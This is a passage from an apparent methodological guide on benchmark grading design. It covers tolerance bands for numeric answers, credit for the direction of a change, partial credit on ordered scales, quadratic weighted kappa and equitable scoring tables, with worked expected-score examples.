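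*Holistic Evaluation of Multimodal LLMs on Spatial Intelligence* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adopts VSI-Bench's measure as its standard for all numeric answers. It rescales multiple-choice accuracy so that random guessing earns zero, and its table of rescaled scores includes only the multiple-choice part of VSI-Bench. Numeric questions have no obvious zero point. An answer can be 40% off and still earn marks, so a model can earn some credit without watching the video, just by knowing the usual sizes of rooms and furniture.

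Fermi problems, such as how many jelly beans fill a bucket, call for much wider tolerances because nobody can work out the exact answer. Kalyan, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *How Much Coffee Was Consumed During EMNLP 2019?*, borrowed their scoring from science olympiads, which take off a third of the marks for each order of magnitude (factor of ten) between the answer and the reference. Their continuous version, for an answer A′ and a reference A, is

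score = max(0, 1 − ⅓ × |log₁₀(A′/A)|)

An answer that is off by a factor of two scores 0.90, a factor of ten scores 0.67, and a factor of 1,000 or more scores zero. The rule uses ratios, so an overestimate and an underestimate by the same factor get the same score. If every candidate answer is within a factor of 1,000 of every possible true value, the penalty is proportional to the absolute error in the logarithm, and the median of the answerer's probability distribution gets the highest expected score.

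When a model's beliefs are more spread out, the floor can lower the answer with the highest expected score, as it did for the software project. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.4 to one hundred, 0.3 to ten thousand and 0.3 to one hundred million. The median, ten thousand, earns 0.4 × ⅓ + 0.3 × 1 = 0.43 on average. Answering one hundred earns 0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × ⅓ = 0.50.

Generous partial credit also gives marks to answers that contain no information about the question. Kalyan and colleagues found that answering 1,000 to every question earned an average of 0.22. Their fine-tuned language model, T5, earned no more than 0.21 when it had to answer from the question alone. A reader who saw only 0.21 might have concluded that the model could solve about a fifth of the problems.

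Recent results on the same problems show that a floor can hide large differences between wrong answers. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, tested 15 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters on 529 of the questions. Depending on the model, between 30% and 63% of answers were off by a factor of more than 100. The median error was 1.86 orders of magnitude, the mean was 3.65 and the largest was 142. Because a few absurd answers would dominate an uncapped average, Fortuna and Bertalanič capped the error at five orders of magnitude. This preserves more of the difference between bad and terrible answers than a cap of three. They also reported the share of very large errors separately.

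SimpleQA Verified, a revision of the SimpleQA questions by researchers at Google, sets a separate range for each numeric answer. The original instructions told the grader, a language model, to demand a match to the last significant figure. For the number of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018, the reference was 2,111,578, and the grader rejected an answer of 2,111,532. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, wrote an acceptable range into each reference answer according to the kind of quantity:

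| Kind of number | Allowed error | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Counts up to 50, and quantities that are exact by nature | None | 89 |
| Medium-sized quantities, roughly 51 to 10,000 | About 1% | 84 |
| Large quantities, above 10,000 | About 5% | 12 |

They classed another 16 answers as identifiers or errors instead of quantities. On the 1,073 questions left at that stage, adding the ranges raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 56.5% to 58.4%, with no change to the model. The same revision tightened the rules on hedged wording.

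The categories are a starting point, and applying them still takes judgment. Taken literally, they allow an error of 100 for a true value of 10,000 but 500 for 10,001. For whole numbers from 51 to 99, a 1% band allows no error. The ranges in the published examples depart from the categories where that makes sense. For example, the range for the longitude of Lilongwe is about 0.04 degrees wide, while allowing 1% either way would have made it 0.68 degrees wide.

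*ParseBench-2* (Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tests software that converts documents into text and tables, bases penalties on an error's consequences instead of its size. It sorts errors into severity levels and fixes in advance how much each level must lower the score on a 100-point page. A critical error, one that could mislead a reader, must lower the score by at least 10 points, and a major error by at least 5. A minor error must lower it by between 1 and 25 points, and a harmless variation must bring no deduction.

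This approach can treat equally large errors differently, depending on whether the chart prints its values. Writing 1250 for a printed 1,250 is harmless, but writing 1,350 is a serious error, even though it is only 8% off and would pass a 10% band. When a chart has no printed values and the software has to estimate them from the axis, the metric allows small differences. A single tolerance can't distinguish a misread printed digit from an imprecise estimate.

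The benchmark also limits the score of a mostly correct page that contains a serious mistake. It scores the content recovered, sets a cap equal to 1 minus the penalties for detected errors, and uses the lower of the two. For tables, adding the cap raised the metric's agreement with the severity policy from 50.0 to 87.8 on a scale where 100 is perfect. Doulcet and colleagues acknowledge that the severity levels are their own expert judgment. Someone who uses the documents for another purpose might rank the errors differently.

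### Choosing the width

Errors in the reference answers limit how narrow the band can usefully be. Suppose those errors have a standard deviation of 2%. A model that always gave the true value would pass a 1% band only 38% of the time, and a 5% band 99% of the time. To estimate the error in the references, a designer can compare independent sources for a sample of questions. Haas and colleagues did something similar when they removed questions whose sources disagreed with the reference by more than 5%. Even then, a good source could differ from the reference by 3% on a question where the grader allows only 1%.

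Coarse reference answers cause the same trouble. One set of olympiad questions that Fortuna and Bertalanič used records only the power of ten of each answer. If the true value is 9,000 and the key stores 1,000, a perfect answer appears off by almost an order of magnitude and would lose 0.32 points under the Fermi score.

Reading error adds to this when the model has to estimate a value from a picture. The best guide is how closely careful people agree. When Masry and colleagues checked their own questions, the reviewers accepted differences of less than 1% on estimated values, while the benchmark's band for models is five times as wide. A designer who wants to credit only careful readings could justify a narrower band.

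The widest acceptable band depends on how people will use the number. Carstensen (2026) gives an example from medical research in the paper on *PlotPick*, a tool that extracts data from scientific figures. Two groups in a trial have average scores of 20 and 22, with a standard deviation of 5, so the treatment effect is 0.40 standard deviations. If a model misreads both averages by 5% in opposite directions, the calculated effect is either −0.02 or 0.82. Both pairs of readings would pass a 5% band, but the first would erase the effect and the second would roughly double it. With errors of at most 1%, the effect stays between 0.32 and 0.48.

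The lower limit can be above the upper one. For example, a researcher may need values accurate to 1% when the references are accurate only to 3%. No band works in that case, so the designer needs better references or easier questions. When there is room between the two limits, it helps to write down a few example errors and decide which ones should pass before setting the width. Doulcet and colleagues worked in this order. One of their tests inserted a decimal point into a table cell, turning 35 into 3.5. Their metric at first penalized this error enough in only 56% of the tables, which rose to 98% after they revised the comparison rule.

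The designer should compare the band with the spread of the true answers. If a single number falls within the band on a large share of the questions, the band is too wide for that set, even if it looks reasonable for any one question.

Whatever the width of the band, a program should do the arithmetic. *ChartAgent* (Kaur, Srishankar and colleagues, 2025), which describes a system that answers questions about charts, points out that language models acting as graders enforce a 5% threshold inconsistently and can miss small deviations. Its evaluation uses a language model only to put the answer and the reference into the same format, for example by removing units and converting "M" to millions. Code then checks whether the two numbers are within 5%. When a language model has to do the grading, a reasonable alternative is to write the limits of the range into the reference, as SimpleQA Verified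 does, because the model then only has to compare numbers, not calculate a percentage.

Even a defensible width can decide which system wins. Carstensen compared general-purpose models with DePlot, a small model built to turn charts into tables, on 529 charts from a benchmark called PlotQA. The scores combine the share of true values that a system found with the share of its reported values that were right. Here they are in percent, at four tolerances:

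| System | 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.8 | 83.0 | 89.0 | 92.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.8 | 86.0 | 89.2 | 90.1 |
| DePlot | 82.8 | 85.1 | 87.0 | 87.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 74.3 | 79.1 | 83.2 | 85.7 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 53.3 | 64.9 | 74.0 | 77.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.4 | 55.9 | 70.2 | 75.4 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 31.7 | 42.9 | 56.7 | 64.6 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 is eight points behind DePlot at a 1% tolerance and more than four points ahead at 10%. Both differences are larger than chance would explain. The bottom four systems stay in the same order at every tolerance, but the gaps change. Claude Haiku 4.5 trails DePlot by 42 points at the strictest tolerance and by 12 at the loosest.

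DePlot's advantage at 1% may not mean that it reads charts more precisely in general. Its developers trained it on other charts from PlotQA, and some of the same data series may appear in both the training and test charts. Carstensen couldn't separate the two explanations. The tolerance made less difference on a second benchmark, ChartX, where the same four systems led at both 1% and 10% and DePlot was last or second to last throughout. Carstensen says he chose the 5% tolerance after seeing results, which is a good reason to publish the results at other tolerances too.

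Carstensen and Kaur et al. each checked their results at several tolerances. Other benchmark teams could easily do the same, because regrading stored answers takes seconds and needs no new model runs. Reporting these scores side by side is better than averaging them, because an average hides any change in the ranking between tolerances. An average, such as VSI-Bench's measure, also rewards a different answer from any single band.

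## Giving credit for the right direction

Many benchmark questions ask about the direction and size of a change, such as the effect of a new drug on blood pressure or of a code edit on a program's speed. A forecast of +5% when the true value is +1% would fail most tolerance bands, but it gets the direction right, so some designers give marks for the sign of the change. Direction-only credit gives full marks for the right sign, whatever size the answer states. A common compromise gives half marks for the right sign and full marks if the size is also right.

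### One belief under both rules

Suppose a benchmark question is how a shop's new checkout page will change sales. By the model's estimate, the page will probably bring a modest gain but could fail on some phones. The model gives a probability of 0.35 to a change of +1%, 0.20 to +5%, 0.05 to −1% and 0.40 to −5%. The table shows the expected grade of each answer, with the best in bold.

| Answer | Exact match | Half marks for the sign | Sign only |
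|---|---|---|---|
| +1% | 0.35 | **0.45** | **0.55** |
| +5% | 0.20 | 0.375 | **0.55** |
| −1% | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| −5% | **0.40** | 0.425 | 0.45 |

Exact matching favors −5, the most likely single value. With half marks for the correct sign, an answer of +1 gets full marks with probability 0.35 and half marks with probability 0.20, for an expected score of 0.45. An answer of −5 has an expected score of 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.425, so the best-scoring answer is now a small gain instead of a large loss. This change occurs whenever the correct sign earns more than a third of the marks.

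Sign-only credit rewards any positive answer. But the mean of this belief is 0.35 × 1 + 0.20 × 5 − 0.05 × 1 − 0.40 × 5 = −0.7, so a shop that adopted the page because of a "positive" forecast would lose sales on average.

*Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues, 2015) gives the general result behind this. A penalty that depends only on whether the answer and the truth have the same sign rewards the sign of the median, which here is +1. A grader can reward the sign of the mean instead by making the penalty for a wrong sign equal to the size of the true change. A positive answer then has an expected penalty of 0.05 × 1 + 0.40 × 5 = 2.05, and a negative one has 0.35 × 1 + 0.20 × 5 = 1.35, so the rule rewards "negative".

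Sign-only credit also doesn't depend on the stated size, so answers of +1, +5 and +500 all earn 0.55. If a developer trains a model on such a rule, the reward doesn't push the number towards the model's real estimate, although a reader will probably take it for a forecast. A designer who intends to grade only the sign should therefore ask for the sign without a number.

The half-marks rule constrains the size a little, but a miss by 4 points loses as many marks as a miss by 400. Absolute error is stricter because, as Ehm and colleagues show, it is equivalent to checking whether the answer and the truth fall on the same side of every threshold, not just zero. If the truth is +1, an answer of +5 passes the check at zero but fails at two and four. A designer who wants something in between can check a few thresholds that matter to users.

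### "No change" and lopsided outcomes

Zero has no sign, so a designer has to decide what to do when nothing changes. The choice can alter the best-paying answer. Take a model that gives 40% to no effect, 35% to an increase and 25% to a decrease:

- If "no effect" is a separate answer, it pays best, at 0.40.
- If the grader drops questions where nothing changed, "increase" pays best, because it is right on 35/60, or 58%, of the questions that remain.
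- If the question is simply whether the quantity rose, "no" pays best, at 0.65.

*EconCausal* (2025), a benchmark about cause and effect in economics, gives "no effect" its own label. The model chooses between an increase, a decrease, "None" and "Mixed", which covers effects that vary between subgroups or specifications. The prompt defines "None" as no statistically significant effect. *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (2026) uses the same four definitions. These definitions help, but significance depends on how much data a study had as well as on the effect. The same small effect can be labelled an increase in a large study and "None" in a small one, so part of the mark depends on guessing how precise the study was.

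Direction credit also rewards a model for knowing which way outcomes usually go. *Trading-R1* (2025), which describes a language model trained to trade shares, sorts its training outcomes into five recommended actions: "strong buy" (15%), "buy" (32%), "hold" (38%), "sell" (12%) and "strong sell" (3%). Under exact matching, a model with no information about a particular share would do best by always answering "hold", which would score 0.38. If the grader gave half marks for the right direction, always answering "buy" would score higher, at 0.32 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.395. If the grader scored only direction and excluded the "hold" cases, always answering "buy" would be right 76% of the time.

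The developers deliberately made those labels unbalanced, setting the cut-offs at uneven percentiles to reflect the long-run rise of the market and of the large companies in their data. That may suit a trading system, but a direction accuracy of 76% on such labels would not be evidence of skill.

### Evidence that direction and size come apart

The best model in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* predicted the direction of changes much better than their size. The full results cover five models and 269 proposed changes on eight tasks. In the table, R² measures how well each model predicted the size, and the last column estimates how much of the best proposal's gain a developer would get, on average, by running the model's top-ranked proposal. The estimate measures both gains from the average proposal and assumes bell-shaped distributions.

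| Model | Right direction | R² | Share of the best gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 82% | 0.49 | 70% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 78% | 0.41 | 64% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76% | 0.38 | 62% |
| GLM-5.3 | 72% | 0.18 | 42% |
| Kimi K3 | 69% | 0.13 | 36% |

The two measures rank the models identically, but the models look much more alike on direction. GLM-5.3 is only four points behind GPT-6 Astra on direction but has less than half its R². The R² gap matters more to someone choosing which experiment to run.

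Many of the proposals barely changed the score. When the change was less than a quarter of the typical spread of outcomes on a task, its sign may have depended on how the data happened to be split. When the researchers excluded proposals with changes this small, every model's direction accuracy rose. They ran each proposal only once, so some of the remaining errors may also come from noise in the measured result.

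In half the cases, the researchers asked for changes that would worsen the score, so that a model couldn't do well by always giving the same answer. When asked to improve the score, Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded with 88% of its proposals. On a test made only of such proposals, always answering "better" would have scored 88%, above the best model's 82% on the mixed set. Judging by the reported success rates, about 43% of all proposals improved the score, so always answering "worse" would have been right at most 57% of the time.

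The study concludes that all five models underestimate the size of changes, since Opus 5.5 predicted a change of only about 1.2 standard deviations when the real change was two. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because any uncertain forecaster that reports the mean of its belief will appear to underestimate the largest changes, not all of which could have been foreseen. The published figures also imply that for each extra unit of change Opus 5.5 predicted, the real change was about 0.8 units larger. For Kimi K3, it was about 0.6 units larger. By this measure, the predicted changes were somewhat too large.

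Forecasts that are too large can be worse than no forecast. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CIVWORLDBENCH*, tested this in Freeciv, an open-source strategy game. They saved a game, edited something such as a civilization's treasury, and ran the game on with and without the edit. Models forecast both versions, and the difference between a model's two forecasts counts as its predicted effect. The size score is

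score = 1 − (sum of |predicted effect − real effect|) / (sum of |real effect|)

A perfect forecaster has a size score of 1, and one who always predicts no effect has a score of 0. In the main setting, ten of the eleven models got the direction right more than half the time, yet all eleven had negative size scores. A model's accuracy on direction was also a poor predictor of its size score. GPT-5.6 Sol got the direction right for 63% of effects and had a size score of −0.60, while GLM-5.3 got 57% right and had a size score of −0.25.

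Wrong signs explain only part of this. If the real effect is +2, a forecast of +5 misses by 3, while a forecast of no effect misses by 2. So a forecast with the correct sign does worse than predicting no effect whenever it is more than twice the size of the real effect. Depending on the model, this happened with 17% to 35% of correct-sign forecasts in the main setting, and with up to 44% in games with unfamiliar rules and maps. Very small effects are easy to overestimate this much, but they weren't the whole cause. After Li and colleagues removed roughly the smallest quarter of effects, between 8% and 28% of correct-sign forecasts were still more than twice the size of the real effect. Even when they scored only correct-sign forecasts, six of the eleven models did worse than predicting no effect.

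Chance affects both measures, because two runs of the game drift apart even without a meaningful edit. By the benchmark's estimate, a forecaster who understood the game perfectly would get the direction right for about 71% of all effects, or 92% of those larger than the usual drift, so Claude Opus 5's 65% is closer to the achievable limit than it seems. The negative size scores can't be blamed on drift, though, because a model could have avoided them by predicting no effect.

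The same data show how much direction accuracy depends on the treatment of zeros. Li and colleagues leave out cases where either the real effect or the model's prediction was zero, so a forecaster can protect its direction accuracy by predicting no effect whenever it is unsure. The table gives the recalculated accuracy of three forecasters on 176 real effects. The expert reference is GPT-5.6 Sol with a manual on the game and software tools.

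| Forecaster | Correct signs | Zero forecasts | Accuracy without zeros | Zeros counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert reference | 90 | 59 | 77% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 94 | 35 | 69% | 53% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 | 16 | 64% | 59% |

The order reverses completely. (Opus 5 also gave four unusable answers, which the last column counts as wrong.) With so few effects, the differences between the two models could be due to chance, but the example shows that a direction accuracy means little unless the number of zero forecasts is reported with it. Giving half a mark for a zero is a reasonable compromise when the real effect is never zero. Naming the more likely sign then earns at least half a mark on average, so a forecaster gains nothing by forecasting zero instead. Under that rule, the expert reference scores 68% and both models score 63%.

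Leaving out unchanged cases also hides false alarms. Li and colleagues tested placebo edits, which should have had little or no relevant effect, but most models changed their forecasts almost as much as they did for the real edits. GPT-5.6 Sol's average change was 0.17 on the benchmark's scale for both kinds of edit.

The gap between direction and size is even wider in simulations of human behaviour. In *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026) had models play the participants in 15 published social-science experiments and compared the results with the human ones. They measured effect sizes with Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups.

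| Model | Right direction (42 effects) | Average error in Cohen's d (25 effects) |
|---|---|---|
| Chiron, trained for this task | 90.5% | 0.224 |
| Four general models | 78.6–83.3% | 0.798–3.895 |

Chiron got the direction right for three more of the 42 effects than the best of the other models. Its error on effect size was less than a third of the next best model's. The three frontier models had size errors of 1.254 or more, which was worse than the smaller, unadapted model that the researchers built Chiron from.

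Ye and colleagues attribute the large errors to simulated participants who answer too much alike. If two groups of people differ by half a point and the standard deviation is one point, d is 0.5. If the simulated groups also differ by half a point but have a standard deviation of 0.2, d is 2.5. Both effects have the same sign, so a direction score can't distinguish them. According to *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026), GPT-4 had the same weakness in earlier replications. It reproduced 73% to 81% of published main effects, but they were often larger than in humans.

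An estimate can also have the right direction but be too small. In *Benchmark Illusion* (2026), eight language models replaced human markers in grading essays from an education experiment. The teaching programme had an effect of 0.44 when humans marked the essays. Each model's marks also showed a positive effect, so all eight models would earn full credit for direction, but their estimates ranged from 0.19 to 0.35.

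### When direction is enough

Some decisions depend only on the sign. Ehm and colleagues give the example of a bettor who wins or loses a fixed amount depending on whether an outcome exceeds a threshold. At even odds, the bettor should take the bet whenever the median is above the threshold, which is the choice sign credit rewards. If the bettor could win three times as much as they could lose, the bet is worth taking at any probability above 25%, and the grader should penalize missing a winning bet three times as much as taking a losing one.

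An investor in the same paper pays a fixed price for an uncertain return. Before tax, or if profits and losses are taxed the same way, investing makes sense when the mean return exceeds the price. Similarly, the shop with the new checkout page has only a yes-or-no decision to make, but it needs to know the size of the possible gains and losses, because one large loss can outweigh several small gains. A designer should therefore ask whether the consequences are fixed as well as whether the decision has two options.

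Noise is another reason to give credit for the right direction. *Trading-R1* predicts actions instead of prices because exact price movements are "noisy, unstable" and hard for language models to capture. When most of the variation in an effect's size is random, grading the size closely makes the scores more random too. The sign is usually more stable, unless the effect is close to zero.

People choosing among many options need to know the order of the effects more than their signs or exact sizes. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes proposals to use simulated participants to find the most promising treatment, since their absolute effects are too large, but warns that such rankings are coarser than they appear. In one test by Wang and colleagues, records of experiments on other AI systems raised the rank correlation of a model's predictions for proposed changes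 from 0.72 to 0.78, while its average error in size rose slightly, from 0.0079 to 0.0086. Credit for the right sign would be a poor substitute for a ranking measure here, because it can't distinguish between two proposals that both help.

### Designing a direction score

Scores for direction and size should be reported in separate columns. Under the half-marks rule, an average of 0.5 could come from a model that always gets the sign right but never the size, or from one that is exactly right half the time and has the wrong sign otherwise. It also helps to ask for the two answers in separate fields. For the checkout page, a model graded on squared error should give −0.7 as its estimate, while a model graded on the sign should answer "positive". If the grader takes the sign from the estimate, the model has to accept a worse score on one to do well on the other.

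A minimum effect size keeps noise out of the direction score. Repeated runs, or placebo changes like those in Freeciv, show how large a difference arises by chance, and the designer can use that to set the minimum before seeing any model's answers. But leaving out small effects changes what the rule rewards. If the shop's benchmark counts only changes of at least 2%, the possible truths are +5, with probability 0.20, and −5, with probability 0.40. The answer with the highest expected score becomes "negative", because a large effect is more likely to be negative than positive. Telling the model about the minimum lets it answer the question being graded. Alternatively, the designer can keep the small effects under a label such as "about the same", so that a model still loses marks for predicting a large change when the effect is small.

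Both columns need a baseline that requires no knowledge. For direction, the baseline is to give the more common sign every time, such as "always up", and for size it is to always predict zero. For the checkout page, the best answer, +1, has an expected absolute error of 3.3, which is barely better than the 3.4 for predicting zero. An answer of +5 has an expected absolute error of 5.7, but sign-only credit gives it the same mark as +1.

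Where possible, evaluators should ask for the probability of an increase, a decrease and no change, and grade the reply with a proper scoring rule. A bare "positive" doesn't show whether the model is 55% or 95% sure. For a decision like the shop's, they can also ask for the average size of the change in each direction. The model would then answer that there is a 55% chance of a gain averaging about 2.5% and a 45% chance of a loss averaging about 4.6%, which is enough to work out that the page has an expected loss.

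## Grading answers on an ordered scale

Many benchmark answers are levels on a scale, such as a risk rating or an essay score. Because the levels have an order, designers often give partial credit for answers close to the right level. Suppose a question asks whether a contract carries low, medium or high risk, and the answer depends almost entirely on one clause. The risk is high if a court would enforce the clause and low if it would not. A model assigns a probability of 0.4 to low, 0.2 to medium and 0.4 to high. The grader gives full marks for the right level, half marks for one level off and nothing for two levels off.

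- "Low" earns 0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.50 on average.
- "Medium" earns 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.60.
- "High" earns 0.50, the same as "low".

Suppose "medium" has a 20% chance of being correct on a three-level scale and each end has a 40% chance. "Medium" is the least likely answer, but partial credit can give it the highest expected score. Lowering the credit for a near miss only partly helps. If an answer one level off earns c and an answer two levels off earns nothing, the expected score is 0.2 + 0.8c for "medium" and 0.4 + 0.2c for each end, so "medium" scores best whenever c is more than a third. If a near miss earns half marks, "medium" scores best whenever the two ends are equally likely and "medium" has any chance of being correct.

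### What each kind of credit rewards

On a scale with more levels, the usual form of distance credit falls evenly from full marks for the right level to zero for the largest possible miss. With K levels, an answer d levels off earns 1 − d/(K − 1). With three levels, this is the half-marks rule, since an answer one level off earns 1/2.

If a grader deducts credit in proportion to the number of levels between the answer and the truth, the penalty is absolute error, so the answer with the highest expected score is the median level of the answerer's probability distribution. Moving up one level raises the expected score only if the truth is more likely than not to be above the current level.

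If the penalty grows with the square of the distance from the correct level, the answer with the highest expected score is the level nearest the probability-weighted mean of the level numbers, as with squared error for ordinary numbers. Within-one accuracy works like a tolerance band, giving full marks to any answer no more than one level off. The best answer is then the middle of the three neighbouring levels that together hold the most probability.

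These rules can give the best mark to different answers for the same patient. Suppose a model must choose a triage level from 1 (most urgent) to 5 for someone with chest pain, which is probably either a heart attack or heartburn. The table shows the average marks for each answer, with the best in bold.

| Level | Belief, and marks for exact match | Evenly falling credit | Squared-distance credit | Within one level |
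|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **0.40** | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.15 | **0.61** | 0.78 | **0.60** |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.59 | **0.81** | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

Squared distance rewards answering level 3, even though the model gives that level a very low probability and it would suit neither condition. Giving half marks only for the neighbouring level would instead reward level 1, with an expected score of 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.475. On a long scale, a model has much less incentive to choose an answer it considers unlikely if partial credit stops after one level than if it extends to the far end.

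*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of using language models to grade open-ended work against a rubric. It measures accuracy by normalized mean absolute error, the rescaled average distance between the AI's scores and the experts', which is equivalent to giving credit that falls evenly with distance. A single prompt containing the whole rubric reduced this error by 9 to 25 percentage points and did better than more elaborate methods. An AI grader that assigns substantial probability to both a very high and a very low score would do best on this measure by giving the median of its distribution, even if hardly any expert would give that score.

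### The spacing problem

All of these rules treat one level as a distance, which an ordinal scale doesn't supply.

Under squared distance, the spacing between levels can change which answer has the highest expected score. If the designer makes the step from level 1 to level 2 twice as large as the others, the five levels sit at 0, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The mean of the belief is then 2.35, and the nearest level is level 2 instead of level 3.

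When credit falls evenly with distance from the true answer, the spacing of the scale changes the marks, but the median still earns the most credit on average. If one step counts three times as much as another, moving up across it gains three times as much when the truth is higher and loses three times as much when it isn't. This is a good reason to prefer this kind of credit when nobody can defend a particular spacing.

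Within-one accuracy assumes every pair of neighbouring levels is close enough to count as the same. It also depends heavily on the number of levels. On a three-level scale, a model that always answers "medium" is never more than one level off, so it scores 100%.

### Quadratic weighted kappa

Researchers who test automated essay scoring usually want a measure that gives no credit for chance agreement. *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement* (2026), which tests language models as essay graders, reports exact agreement, agreement within one point and quadratic weighted kappa, among other measures. It describes kappa values above 0.70 as generally acceptable for automated scoring and values above 0.80 as strong. According to Galdran (2023), in *Performance Metrics for Probabilistic Ordinal Classifiers*, kappa is also one of two recommended measures for grading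 medical images by severity, where researchers customarily increase the penalty with the square of the distance between grades.

The formula is

κ = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼ Oᵢⱼ) / (Σ wᵢⱼ Eᵢⱼ), with wᵢⱼ = (i − j)²

Here Oᵢⱼ is the share of questions on which the model answered level i and the correct answer was level j. Eᵢⱼ is the share expected if someone shuffled the model's answers at random among the questions. Kappa is therefore 1 minus the model's average squared error divided by the average squared error of its shuffled answers. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than shuffling.

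Kappa divides squared error by a quantity that also depends on the answers, so it rewards different answers than squared error does. For example, suppose half the questions on a test lean low and half lean high. On the low-leaning questions, a well-calibrated model assigns probabilities of 0.5 to low, 0.2 to medium and 0.3 to high, and on the high-leaning questions it assigns the reverse.

| Strategy | Average squared error | Same, after shuffling | Kappa |
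|---|---|---|---|
| Always "medium" | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| The more likely end | 1.4 | 1.8 | 0.22 |

Squared error rewards "medium" on every question. Kappa gives that strategy nothing, because shuffling identical answers changes nothing, and rewards committing to an end.

A second way of writing kappa shows how far this goes:

κ = 2 × covariance / (variance of answers + variance of truths + squared difference between their means)

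Suppose a model's estimates are the means of well-calibrated beliefs and have a correlation of 0.6 with the truth. If we ignore rounding to whole levels, reporting these estimates unchanged gives a kappa of 0.53. Moving every estimate away from the overall average until the estimates vary as much as the true values raises kappa to 0.60, the highest value this kind of stretching can reach, but also raises the average squared error by 25%. Kappa therefore rewards exaggerated estimates that squared error penalizes. A developer who uses kappa to choose the cut-offs between levels will tend to place more answers at the ends of the scale.

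Kappa is a statistic for a whole test and doesn't give a mark for each answer. A designer can't work out which answer to a single question would score best, because each answer's effect on kappa depends on the answers to all the other questions.

Kappa and exact agreement can give different impressions of the same judge. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) used language models as judges and compared their verdicts with the combined labels of five experts. On a five-level score for the structure of a proposed law, the judge matched the experts exactly only 66.7% of the time, but the quadratic weighted kappa was 0.84. Kappas between pairs of experts ranged from 0.74 to 0.90. The paper argues that exact agreement understates the judge's quality because it counts a miss by one level the same as a larger one.

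If the scores had been spread evenly over the five levels and every miss had been by one level, kappa would have been about 0.92. A kappa of 0.84 therefore means that either some misses were larger or the scores were bunched together, and only a table of the answers given against the correct answers can show which.

Bunching matters because it lowers the divisor. Suppose 90% of essays deserve a 4 on a five-point scale, 5% a 3 and 5% a 5. A grader that always gives a 4 is off by one point on one essay in ten, yet has a kappa of 0. *Exposía* (2026), a study of feedback on student research proposals, avoids this by reporting squared-distance agreement without correcting for chance, since corrected measures can mislead when most labels are the same. But the uncorrected measure gives the constant grader 0.994, which is just as misleading in the other direction. Reporting both measures, along with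 the score of the best constant answer, avoids both problems.

A high kappa also shows only that two sets of scores agree. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), AI judges agreed with each other more than with the reference labels in every comparison. Their average kappas ranged from 0.34 to 0.70 with each other and from 0.18 to 0.53 with the labels. The study also reports each judge's offset, which is its average level minus the average labelled level. The offset is a simple way to detect a judge that is consistently too generous or harsh.

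### Scores that pay nothing for a constant answer

Meteorologists addressed the incentive to choose the middle level decades ago. Monthly rainfall forecasts often use the levels "below normal", "near normal" and "above normal". In 1992, Gandin and Murphy criticized a scoring table equivalent to reducing credit evenly with each level of error, because it encouraged forecasters to predict "near normal" more often than it occurred. They proposed equitable scores, under which every constant forecast and every random forecast has the same expected score.

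Without equitability, a forecaster with some skill can rank below one with none, as Hogan, Ferro and colleagues (2010) explain in *Equitability revisited*. On a test with three equally likely levels (low, medium and high) and half marks for being one level off, always answering "medium" earns 0.67 on average. A model that never answers "medium", but picks the correct end 60% of the time when the truth is low or high, earns only 0.57, even though it knows something about the questions.

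Equitability alone doesn't determine the marks, so a designer needs further conditions. A method published by Gerrity in 1992, which Rodwell, Richardson and Hewson (2010), in *A New Equitable Score Suitable for Verifying Precipitation in NWP*, describe, builds the table from yes-or-no questions:

1. Split the scale at each boundary between levels. With three levels, this gives "is it above low?" and "is it high?"
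2. For each split, deduct 1 for an answer on the wrong side. For an answer on the correct side, give the probability of the other side divided by the probability of this one, so that the rarer side earns more. With equally likely levels, being right about the one-level side earns (2/3) ÷ (1/3) = 2, and being right about the two-level side earns 0.5.
3. Average the marks over the splits.

If the model answers "low" and the truth is low, it earns 2 on one split and 0.5 on the other, for an average of 1.25. The full table is:

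| Answer | Truth: low | Truth: medium | Truth: high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.25 | −0.25 | −1 |
| Medium | −0.25 | 0.50 | −0.25 |
| High | −1 | −0.25 | 1.25 |

Each row adds up to zero, so any constant answer scores zero on average, while a perfect model scores (1.25 + 0.50 + 1.25)/3 = 1. The model that picks the correct end 60% of the time now scores 0.15, more than any constant answer.

For the contract, "low" and "high" each have an expected score of 0.4 × 1.25 − 0.2 × 0.25 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.05. "Medium" has an expected score of 0.2 × 0.50 − 0.8 × 0.25 = −0.10, so it is now the lowest-scoring answer instead of the highest.

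The correction can go too far. Suppose a model gives low a probability of 0.35, medium 0.60 and high 0.05. "Medium" scores 0.20 on average and "low" scores 0.24, so the model does better by giving an answer that is probably wrong by its own estimates. Exact matching and half marks would both favor "medium". Taggart and Loveday show that, with three levels, the middle one has the highest average score under this rule only if neither end is more likely than usual, however likely the middle is.

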